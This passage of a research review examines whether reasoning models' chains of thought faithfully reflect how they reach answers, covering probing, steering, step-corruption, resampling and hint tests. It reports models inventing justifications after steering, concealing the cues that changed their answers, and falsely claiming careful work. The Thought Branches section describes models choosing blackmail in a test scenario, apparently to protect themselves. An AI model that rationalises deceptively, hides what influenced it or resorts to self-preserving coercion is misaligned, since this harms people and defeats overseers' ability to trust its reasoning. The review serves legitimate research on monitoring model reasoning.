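| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering along an unrelated direction never reversed a decision, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the network.

The steered traces often justified the new choice, giving readers a false account of why the model acted. When a user asked to play "Baby Shark" and the only available function was for setting the volume, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. After steering, it noted the same limitation, reasoned that the user might want the volume function anyway, and set the volume to 100. In When2Call cases where steering had pushed Qwen3-4B into calling a tool, two judge models agreed on how to classify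 58 of the traces. They judged that in 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user intentions to support the call.

This doesn't show that the decision was final before the first word. The researchers steered the model throughout its reasoning as well as at the start, so they may have changed the decision along the way. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer with reasoning on than with it off. With reasoning off, the strongest steering reversed between 18% and 29% of decisions. If the reasoning only justified a decision that was already fixed, turning it on should have made little difference.

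### What an early answer proves

If a probe can predict the answer early in the trace, the activations already contain information about that answer. The later text is performative only if the model has also settled on the answer and further steps cannot change it.

One problem is that a probe may detect words the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used puzzles in which the reasoning names several candidate answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A probe trained to find the final answer at the same point did so only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. A probe that finds the final answer just before the trace names it may therefore be detecting only the upcoming name.

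This probably doesn't explain the results from *Reasoning Theater*. When Han and colleagues used the same kind of probe on Qwen3-8B with MMLU questions, it could read the final answer much more easily than the next option mentioned. The probe beat a simple baseline by 40 points even before the trace referred to any option by letter.

A model that can answer correctly without reasoning may still not have settled on its answer partway through a worked solution. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested two versions of Olmo-3-7B, a fully documented open model, on 100 addition problems. Without reasoning, they got 99% and 98% right. When given two thirds of a worked solution and made to answer immediately, they got between 17% and 22% right. With the complete reasoning, accuracy returned to between 89% and 96%.

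The interruption may partly explain the drop in the middle, since a model stopped halfway through a column of digits may output a partial result. Dalton avoided that problem in a second test, which used ten sums that both versions could do without reasoning. For each sum, Dalton gave them a complete trace that ended in a wrong answer. One version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the other did so seven times, so the trace usually overrode the answer they could have given without it.

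Some early answers influence the outcome. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes probes that read the final answer before the reasoning began, and steering along the direction they found changed the model's answer. In Dalton's experiments, by contrast, probes could read whether a column of the sum involved a carry, but steering along that direction had no reliable effect. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether a readable signal affects the output.

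*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models, including R1-0528, wrote after first reaching a possible answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of the later passages arrived at the same answer again, and mostly fewer than 2% corrected a mistake. Continuing past the first answer took between 17% and 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. That is a small gain for so many tokens, but a model can really be checking its answer even if the check usually confirms it.

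The evidence for early answers is also weakest where a problem needs many dependent steps. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes a model trained to determine whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. A probe's accuracy at predicting the answer stayed near 50% while the model wrote out its count, and passed 90% only after the last digit. On easier questions, the probe picked up a rough signal early. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in a test on partial traces, the probability of the final answer kept rising towards the end for nearly all the models.

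These results make R1's traces on recall questions doubtful as records of how it reached its answers. If R1 had the answer before it wrote "I need to recall", that sentence puts events in the wrong order. An early answer doesn't show how the network found it, however. The traces are more credible on hard questions, where the answer develops along with the text, but even there the timing shows only that the text could have contributed, not that the network followed the written steps.

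### Steps the teacher could skip

The student may still need reasoning that the teacher didn't. Boppana and colleagues repeated their MMLU-Redux measurements on four students distilled from R1. These are the accuracies of the best probe for each model, averaged over all positions in the trace:

| Model | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 55.4% |
| R1-distilled 7B | 64.5% |
| R1-distilled 14B | 71.8% |
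| R1-distilled 32B | 73.4% |
| R1-0528, 671B | 88.0% |

For R1, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. For the 7B, 14B and 32B students, it stayed fairly flat until late in the trace. For the 1.5B student, it began near chance and climbed sharply in the second half. Boppana and colleagues suggest that larger models store more knowledge in their parameters, so they can recall answers that smaller models have to work out.

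Some of the difference may come from the probes. They failed to detect the answer at many layers of the 14B and 32B students, possibly because the probes' training was unstable. The students also learned from the original R1, while the measurements used the later version. But the trend is in the expected direction at every size.

A trace can be useful to the student even if it is performative for the teacher. If R1 recalls that 17 × 24 = 408, the partial products in its trace don't show how it reached the answer, but a small student that can't recall the answer can use them to calculate it.

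The teacher may leave out steps that the student needs. When a question depends on a single fact, as with "New World Order", going through the options three times won't teach that fact to a student that doesn't know it. *Reasoning Theater* doesn't include a training experiment that would distinguish these cases.

In a related experiment, Kang and colleagues took correct traces from Qwen3-8B that reached the answer repeatedly, and cut them at different points, from the first time the answer appeared to the sixth. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set, using the same total number of tokens. Students trained on traces cut at the sixth answer scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on traces cut at the first, even though they saw only about half as many problems.

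Nearly all of that gain, 3.75 points, came from getting the first answer right more often rather than correcting mistakes. Kang and colleagues suspect that the repeated solutions show students more ways to approach a problem. Longer examples might also help for some other reason, and the experiment covers only the text after a written answer, not the steps before it. Still, removing these passages made the students worse, even though the passages almost never changed the teacher's answer.

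## Which of the written steps does the answer depend on?

Interrupting a trace shows how much the text after the cut contributes, but not which steps the answer depends on. To study a single step, researchers change it and measure the effect on the answer. They may delete the step, corrupt it (usually by altering a number), or resample it. To resample, they go back to the point just before the step, let the model write many new continuations, and compare the answers with those it reaches when the step is kept.

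Suppose a model's solution to 17 × 24 includes a partial product and, near the end, a check. These invented figures give the model's confidence in 408, meaning the probability it assigns to that answer, before and after someone corrupts each line:

| Original line | Corrupted line | Confidence, line intact | Confidence, line corrupted | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 ÷ 24 = 17 | 408 ÷ 24 = 19 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
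| 17 × 4 = 68 | 17 × 4 = 78 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

By this test, the answer depends heavily on the partial product and hardly at all on the check. A reader couldn't tell that from the wording, since both lines are correct and relevant. The fall for the check may be small because the model never used the check, because it detected the false division and disregarded it, or because the other lines were enough to support the answer.

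### Corrupting a step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, turned this kind of test into a True Thinking Score. The latest version of their study covers eleven open models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. They shift each number in a step by up to 3, or delete the step if it has no numbers, and then make the model answer at once. They do this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps altered too:

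score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

The second test can detect a step that the model is able to use but doesn't need. In the invented example, corrupting the check alone lowered confidence in 408 by only 0.02. Suppose that when the earlier lines are wrong, confidence is 0.60 with the check intact and 0.10 with it corrupted, a drop of 0.50. The check's score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26.

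Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, the largest model, and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. A few steps had most of the influence. When the R1-distilled 7B model worked on AIME problems, its steps scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, and they appeared between influential ones.

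The score does identify steps a model can do without. Nemotron3-Super kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. They also fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of its own traces, shortened by removing low-scoring steps. The smaller model's accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of one third. The abstract gives the reduction as 66%, but that is roughly the share that remained.

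Whether a model uses a step seems to depend on its internal state as well as the text. Zhao and colleagues took the difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and used it to steer models on steps containing an error the models had been ignoring. At the most responsive layer, this made the R1-distilled 7B model give a wrong answer in 55% of cases on one set of competition problems, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. The effect was weaker in the R1-distilled Llama model, at 18%.

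The score's main weakness is that the model has to answer immediately after the step. A plan such as "convert the number to decimal first" can't make the model more confident in an answer it hasn't worked out yet, even if the whole solution follows from that plan. Later steps scored higher on average, which this design would tend to produce anyway.

### Is there a point after which steps stop mattering?

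Ye, Loffgren and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step and cut off everything after it. They measured the margin by which the right answer led the best wrong one, using the network's raw scores and a scaling factor that makes models comparable. Their measure, Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD), is the percentage of this margin that disappears:

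NLDD = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, NLDD is −50, meaning the model becomes more confident in the right answer after the corruption.

They tested three models on 100 problems from each of three tasks. On grade-school mathematics, NLDD was about 96 for both Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, and 61.5 for Gemma 2 9B. On logical deductions, NLDD was 84.3 for DeepSeek-Coder, 20.6 for Llama and −52.5 for Gemma, although Gemma got 99% of the deductions right.

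Ye and colleagues describe Gemma's deductions as post-hoc rationalisation. However, the models could output at most 30 tokens, so the researchers probably supplied the traces. If so, the result shows that Gemma didn't need the traces, which may have interfered with its answers. It doesn't show that Gemma writes traces to justify answers it already has.

They also report a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through a trace, after which further steps have little effect or a negative one. They define it as the step where corruption does the most damage on average, leaving out the first step:

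| Model | Mathematics (8 steps) | Bracket matching (12 steps) | Deduction (16 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 9 | 11 |

These positions range from 63% of the way through to the very end, so the horizon is less consistent than the summary suggests. For two models, the peak on the deduction task is the last step, so there are no later steps that could have stopped mattering. The test also does not separate the effect of corrupting a step from the effect of losing all the steps after it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may mean only that the earlier steps were already sufficient. Their horizon is therefore not a safe guide to where a trace can be cut.

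### Deleting a sentence

Deletion doesn't require access to a model's internals, so researchers can use it on commercial models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied it to 16 models and up to six tasks. They had each model reason step by step, removed one sentence, and showed the model the question again with the remaining sentences. These are the percentages of deletions that changed the answer for some of the models:

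| Model | Sentiment of film reviews | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| R1-distilled 32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4% | 88.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 28.4% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |

The figures also vary a lot between tasks for the same model. Kimi's rises to 39.0% when it sorts news stories by topic, and o4-mini's falls to 24.4% on medical questions.

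Low figures from deletion tests are hard to interpret because the remaining text may still contain the answer. If a solution gives the answer, 408, in three sentences, the model can still copy it from the other two after one is deleted.

Some of the high figures look like measurement errors. When o4-mini saw a review and one sentence of its own reasoning, it matched its original verdict only 1.6% of the time, although random guessing between the two possible verdicts would match about half the time. Blank or unreadable replies that the software counted as changed answers would explain both this figure and the 88.3%. Kimi's 3% accuracy on sentiment without reasoning is just as implausible. Basu and Chakraborty found one such fault in the software that read answers to the news task. After they fixed it, Claude's figure fell from 73% to 3.5%.

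These problems weaken their conclusion that a model's steps matter when its developer has used RL to train it to reason. The R1 models they tested were also distilled students, trained with SFT and not RL. xAI hadn't disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, so they put it in the group without RL training for reasoning partly because of how it behaved in the test, which makes the comparison circular.

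A smaller experiment in the same study is more convincing. Basu and Chakraborty wrote reviews with either one clear cue or several conflicting ones, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. Deleting a sentence changed Claude's verdict 3% of the time with a single cue and 35% of the time with conflicting cues. DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern less strongly. A sentence is more likely to affect the verdict when the others point to a different answer.

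### Resampling from a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model finish its reasoning instead of making it answer at once. They chose ten MATH problems that the R1-distilled 14B model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. From every sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. They then compared the answers reached with the original sentence with those reached when the model wrote something different in meaning:

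importance = D(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original sentence)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, overlooking that the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Its chance of eventually getting the right answer declined until the thirteenth sentence, where it decided to convert the number to decimal, and then rose sharply. It calculated 419,430 and reached the correct answer, 19. When forced to answer right after the thirteenth sentence, the model had an accuracy of zero, because it hadn't done the conversion yet.

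The two methods also rank types of sentence differently. With forced answers, calculations had the largest effect. With resampling, the most influential sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including backtracking. Bogdan and colleagues call such sentences thought anchors. These findings are compatible because a calculation can supply a number the answer needs, but once the plan is in place, the model will usually do that calculation in any continuation.

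The R1-distilled Llama 8B model gave similar results on the same problems. But the sample is small and was deliberately limited to problems where the outcome was uncertain. Both models are also students of R1, so the study doesn't show whether R1's own traces have anchors or whether the students inherited them.

### Spare routes and unnatural edits

A trace for 17 × 24 might add 340 and 68, then check the result with 17 × 25 − 17. If any one line is deleted, the remaining lines still include a complete calculation of 408, so every line may look unnecessary even if the model uses both calculations.

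Basu and Chakraborty try to rule this out for the models with low scores. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, deleting one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so at most 1/k of deletions should change the answer. From GPT-5.4's 0.1% on sentiment, they infer at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd. But their inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, and two complete routes are enough to reduce the figure to zero, because deleting a step from one leaves the other intact.

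Resampling has a related problem, because a model can write the removed idea again a few lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace before measuring the effect. They tested R1-0528 and three other models in a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. Sentences about self-preservation, such as one that put the model's survival above other ethical considerations, disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing these sentences, which a reader would naturally take as the motive, had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Removing plans had a larger effect.

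An edit can also have little effect because the new text doesn't fit the trace. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from another context usually had little effect on the final decision. Sentences the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. The model's own sentences may also have been more relevant to the situation, so naturalness may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results show that a weak response to an artificial edit is poor evidence that a step is unimportant.

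Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that editing a written step can change how the model gets its answer. They gave gpt-oss-20b 256 pairs of three-digit numbers to add, with the working in a fixed format. When they altered a digit in one step, the next number changed to match 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered one about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

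To find out why, they examined attention, the mechanism that controls which earlier tokens the network draws on. They recorded attention patterns from ordinary sums and imposed them on runs with an altered digit. For one of the addition steps, these were the results:

| Attention pattern during the altered run | Next number matched the altered digit |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Copied from other altered runs | 14.7% |
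| Copied from ordinary runs | 73.3% |

The second row shows that copying a pattern isn't enough to make the model follow the error. Most likely, the model normally uses this step but detects the altered digit and uses something else instead. If so, a standard corruption test would underestimate the step's role in an unedited trace. The evidence comes from simple addition, and most other steps showed the pattern less clearly, so we can't conclude that most low scores have this cause.

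Corrupting a step can also exaggerate its role. In Dalton's addition experiments, the model usually adopted the wrong result from a complete trace, even when it could answer without reasoning. A large fall in confidence shows that a line can influence the model, but in an ordinary run the model might have reached the same answer without that line.

### Can a reader find the important steps?

Resampling every step of every trace takes a lot of compute, so it would help if a person or another model could identify the important steps by reading. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) describe two similar steps in a solution to a geometry problem. In one, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and its chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. In the other, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the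 chance rose from about 52% to 94%. A careful reader might have guessed that the second step mattered more because it is more specific, but would have had to pick it out from more than 300 steps.

Du and colleagues collected solutions to 180 mathematics problems from small Qwen3 models and generated 50 continuations from each step. They called a step consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off were consequential.

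They then had other models look for the consequential steps using only the text. The best judge without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about a ninth of what the noise in the measurements would have allowed. Fine-tuning judges for the task helped mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. These figures show how many of the top 0.5% of steps, as ranked by the fine-tuned judges, were consequential:

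| Solution ended in | Consequential among top-ranked steps | Highest score the noise allows |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 55% to 60% | about 61% |
| A right answer | 8% to 16% | 72% |

Du and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions may be easier for a judge partly because the model often produces the wrong answer abruptly at the end, so the judge can do well by selecting the sentence that states it. Correct solutions matter more for teacher traces, because developers usually discard the wrong ones. A larger judge might do better, although size made little difference among the fine-tuned judges.

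Even a perfect reader might not be able to tell from the text alone which steps the answer depends on. The same sentence could keep a small model from failing but make no difference to a larger one that would have recovered without it. Its importance depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which a single trace doesn't show.

A developer who shortens traces by removing steps that look redundant may therefore remove some that the teacher relied on. Someone who reads a trace to explain an answer may also misjudge which steps the answer depended on. The large effects in these experiments are good evidence that some written steps help produce answers, but attributing an answer to a particular line requires testing that line with the model that wrote it. A line with no measurable effect may still accurately describe something the model computed, if the model could also reach the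 answer another way.

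## Does a trace that leaves out a cause misreport the reasoning?

Editing a trace can only test the lines it contains. To study causes that a trace leaves out, researchers use the hint test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the cue.

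Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always A. Claude 1.0 normally judged the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" plausible, because shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. With the reordered examples, it chose A, "implausible", and wrote that "eighteen" probably meant a yard line in American football or golf. Cues like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. Of 426 explanations that supported the cued answers, only one mentioned the cue.

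### How often R1 mentions the cue

Reasoning models are more likely than ordinary models to describe what influenced their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that when a professor's opinion changed R1's answer, R1 described its influence 59% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, did so 7% of the time. The judge model counted a trace only if it described the opinion's effect on the answer, not if it merely repeated the opinion.

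Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they found rates of 39% for R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young then repeated the test on R1 and 11 other open models. These are the results for R1:

| Study | Cue | R1 mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | Professor's opinion | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | Long argument for one option | 34% |
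| Chua and Evans | Black square beside one option | 25% |
| Chua and Evans | Answer inserted as R1's own earlier reply | 6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Six kinds of hint | 39% |
| Young, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Six kinds, worded more explicitly | 74.8% |
| Young, keyword search followed by judges | The same traces | 94.8% |

The last two rows differ only in how Young counted. The keyword search accepted any trace that used words such as "professor said", while Claude judged whether the answer depended on the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young shows that the choice of method can also reverse rankings. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by another. So these figures don't show that R1 became more faithful between 2025 and 2026, and none of them is a definitive faithfulness rate for R1.

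The kind of hint also affects how often a model acknowledges it. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most tests use hints that point to wrong answers, but developers mostly keep traces that end in right ones, so the result for helpful hints may be the better guide to teacher traces.

A dataset built from the explanations that users see could lack information that was in the raw reasoning trace. By keyword count, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning traces but never in its final answers.

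In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. Their cues revealed the user's opinions rather than an answer. In one scenario, a county board is voting on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model can learn the user's politics from a short profile or from raw material such as emails and browsing history. The researchers put this information in either the user's message or a tool result, then checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

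All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a user message, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the opinion from raw material. The gpt-oss models often followed the cues and seldom recorded doing so, although gpt-oss-120b had the second-highest score in Young's test, at 84.9%. A model may report a professor's opinion but not a user's.

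Training can produce traces that leave out a cause. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes an experiment in which a model was trained on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct. Under ordinary RL, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but rarely mentioned them. The reward depended on the answer, so it did not encourage the model to report where the answer came from.

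### Contradictions without a planted cue

A planted cue is artificial, and models might behave differently without one. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictory answers instead. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which exactly one answer should be yes, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X, and sampled ten answers to each question.

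Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. In a larger sample, it answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might find it convincing.

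Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for R1 (about 18 pairs) and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. Rates in earlier versions of the study were between 3.2% and 19.6%, but they fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions.

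A bias towards "no" may not explain every contradiction. The order of the names might affect which facts a model recalls. In about half the unfaithful pairs, the facts changed while the type of argument stayed the same. For instance, a model might give the same film two release dates. But in a median of 18% of pairs, the model used the same facts and changed only the argument, which is harder to explain by differences in recall.

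They also found false claims of rigour in traces with right answers. One problem asks for which n there are positive integers satisfying 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, claimed a "careful examination of the constraints", and concluded that only n = 1 works. The trace contains no such examination, and in a separate chat the same model judged the step invalid. A filter that checks only final answers would still keep such traces, because the answers are correct. Reasoning models took these shortcuts less often than ordinary models.

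### Is an omission a false report?

Barez and colleagues use much of this evidence to argue that a chain of thought doesn't explain the model's answer. For the hint test, the argument runs:

1. A cue changed the model's answer.
2. The trace does not mention the cue.
3. An explanation has to disclose the critical causes of the answer.
4. So the trace does not explain the answer, even if every step sounds reasonable.

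The conclusion follows if one accepts the third premise, which is part of Barez and colleagues' definition of faithfulness. Their advice is milder than their title, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They would keep using traces to communicate, but would not treat them as sufficient evidence of how a model works without further checks.

They go further when they conclude that traces "often operate as post-hoc rationalisations". An omission alone can't establish that. In the Rooney example, the pattern in the prompt may have led the model straight to A, and the model may then have added the remark about American football to justify it. Or the pattern may have made the model more likely to read "eighteen" as a yard line, which then led it to A. In the second case, the trace is an accurate record of biased reasoning but omits the source of the bias.

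In their reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test wrongly counts incompleteness as unfaithfulness. A network does many things at once, so any short account in words must leave most of them out.

That defence works well for a trace that omits minor influences, but it is weaker when the omitted cue reversed the answer. Saying that a professor chose B takes about ten words, and reasoning models write hundreds or thousands, so length doesn't seem to explain the omission. In Young's test, OLMo-3-7B had the longest traces, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and mentioned the hint 56.9% of the time. The median for gpt-oss-120b was 951 tokens, and it mentioned the hint 84.9% of the time.

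Zaman and Srivastava also ran other tests on traces that had failed the hint test. They started with three small models, for which at least 80% of traces failed in every setting. In one test, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with the black-square hint. In another, they trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer without a trace changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the traces they could test had a step that changed this answer when forgotten.

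These results show that many of the traces contained something the model relied on, but not that the traces were accurate accounts. The tests measure something different from the hint test, since a trace can affect the answer without revealing why the model wrote that trace.

### More samples, more mentions

If a model leaves out the hint only because each trace is a partial account, other traces for the same question should sometimes include it. Zaman and Srivastava test this with a measure called faithful@k, adapted from pass@k. For each question they take the n sampled traces that switched to the hinted answer and count the c that mention the hint. The chance that k traces drawn from the n include at least one mention is

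faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose ten traces switch to the hinted answer and two of them mention the hint:

| Traces drawn (k) | Draws with no mention | faithful@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 28 of 45 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 56 of 252 | 0.78 |

With the professor hint, the measure reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. When the hint was a black square or an answer in the question's metadata, drawing more traces made little difference for any of the three models. For Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, drawing more traces raised the measure with all three hints.

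Zaman and Srivastava conclude that tight token limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness. But their experiment doesn't test token limits, because they drew more traces without making each one longer. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint, so it has to rise with k whenever some traces mention the hint and others don't. If only 13% of traces mention it, faithful@16 is still 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89.

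They reply that if mentions were a matter of luck, the curves would rise in a similar way for every hint. But luck would produce different curves if some hints were more likely than others to be mentioned in a given trace. A hint with a 0.2% chance of being mentioned per trace has a faithful@16 of only about 0.03, so its curve looks flat. Differences in how often the model mentions each hint could therefore produce the whole pattern.

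The judge also made errors. According to human labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. False reports accumulate as k grows. If a judge falsely reported a mention in 5% of traces, faithful@16 would reach 0.56 for a model that never mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the other two tests using only traces without hint words, and those findings held, but they don't report a similar check for faithful@k.

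The measure shows that a model can sometimes report the hint. For training data, the relevant value is usually faithful@1, because a student learns from the traces the developer collected, not from others the teacher might have written.

### Does the hint act through the text?

Their best evidence comes from swapping traces between versions of a question. Let p be the probability the model gives to the hinted answer. In these invented figures, the trace written with the hint never mentions it:

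| Question shown | Trace shown | p |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.30 |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.55 |

The direct effect of the hint is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Its indirect effect, which passes through the trace, is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. If the trace were a justification that had no effect on the answer, the indirect effect would be zero.

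With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and sometimes larger than the direct effect. With the metadata hint, which states the answer outright, the direct effect was usually larger. Qwen3-32B's traces, however, made the hinted answer less likely with the metadata hint.

A trace that omits the hint can still be part of how the hint changes the answer, which counts against calling all such traces post-hoc. But the same is true of a misleading argument. In an example from Chua and Evans, a model that had seen a professor's opinion wrote that the Hohokam culture "is associated with the temple-mound builders", though the mound builders were the Mississippians. That sentence would make a model more likely to answer "Hohokam" even without the professor's opinion, but readers can't learn from it why the model wrote it.

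### Work that has to be written down

A network can do only a limited amount of sequential work before it writes a token, which is also a reason to expect traces to matter on hard problems. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) put numbers on this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between one readable token and the next. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step, so adding eight numbers in pairs has a depth of three.

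For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate a depth of at most

11,322 + 20 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the text adds only 20. The argument is then:

1. Some problems need a longer chain of operations than the network can complete before writing a token.
2. In a standard transformer, the only way to carry a result from the last layers back to the first is to write a token.
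3. So a model that works out the answer to such a problem must pass some of the work through its text.

The argument doesn't apply if the model recalls or guesses the answer. The depth of 11,662 is also only an upper bound, so it doesn't show which problems are hard enough to require written steps. It leaves room for a lot of hidden arithmetic, certainly enough for 17 × 24. One has to test whether a given model can solve a given problem without writing out steps, though the closer match between text and internal answer on hard questions is what we would expect if the argument is right.

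It still seems to hold for current models. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, 2026) found that depth has grown slowly across open models. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4. Designs that pass activations instead of tokens from one step to the next could greatly increase the depth.

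The argument shows only that the model uses the text. Both groups have to decide in advance which parts of the computation count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens whose meanings come from pre-training on human text, even if later RL makes the trace illegible. A model could in principle write "340" and use it to carry some other piece of information. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a readable token is only a snapshot of part of the computation and far from an explanation of it. They add that models imitate written human reasoning, so the text often does set out the steps. That is plausible, but it rests on how models learn, not on the limit on depth.

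The argument is also compatible with the hint results. The model has to write down some of a long calculation, but following a cue such as a professor's advice takes so little computation that the model may not mention the cue, even if it determined the answer.

### What the rates mean for training data

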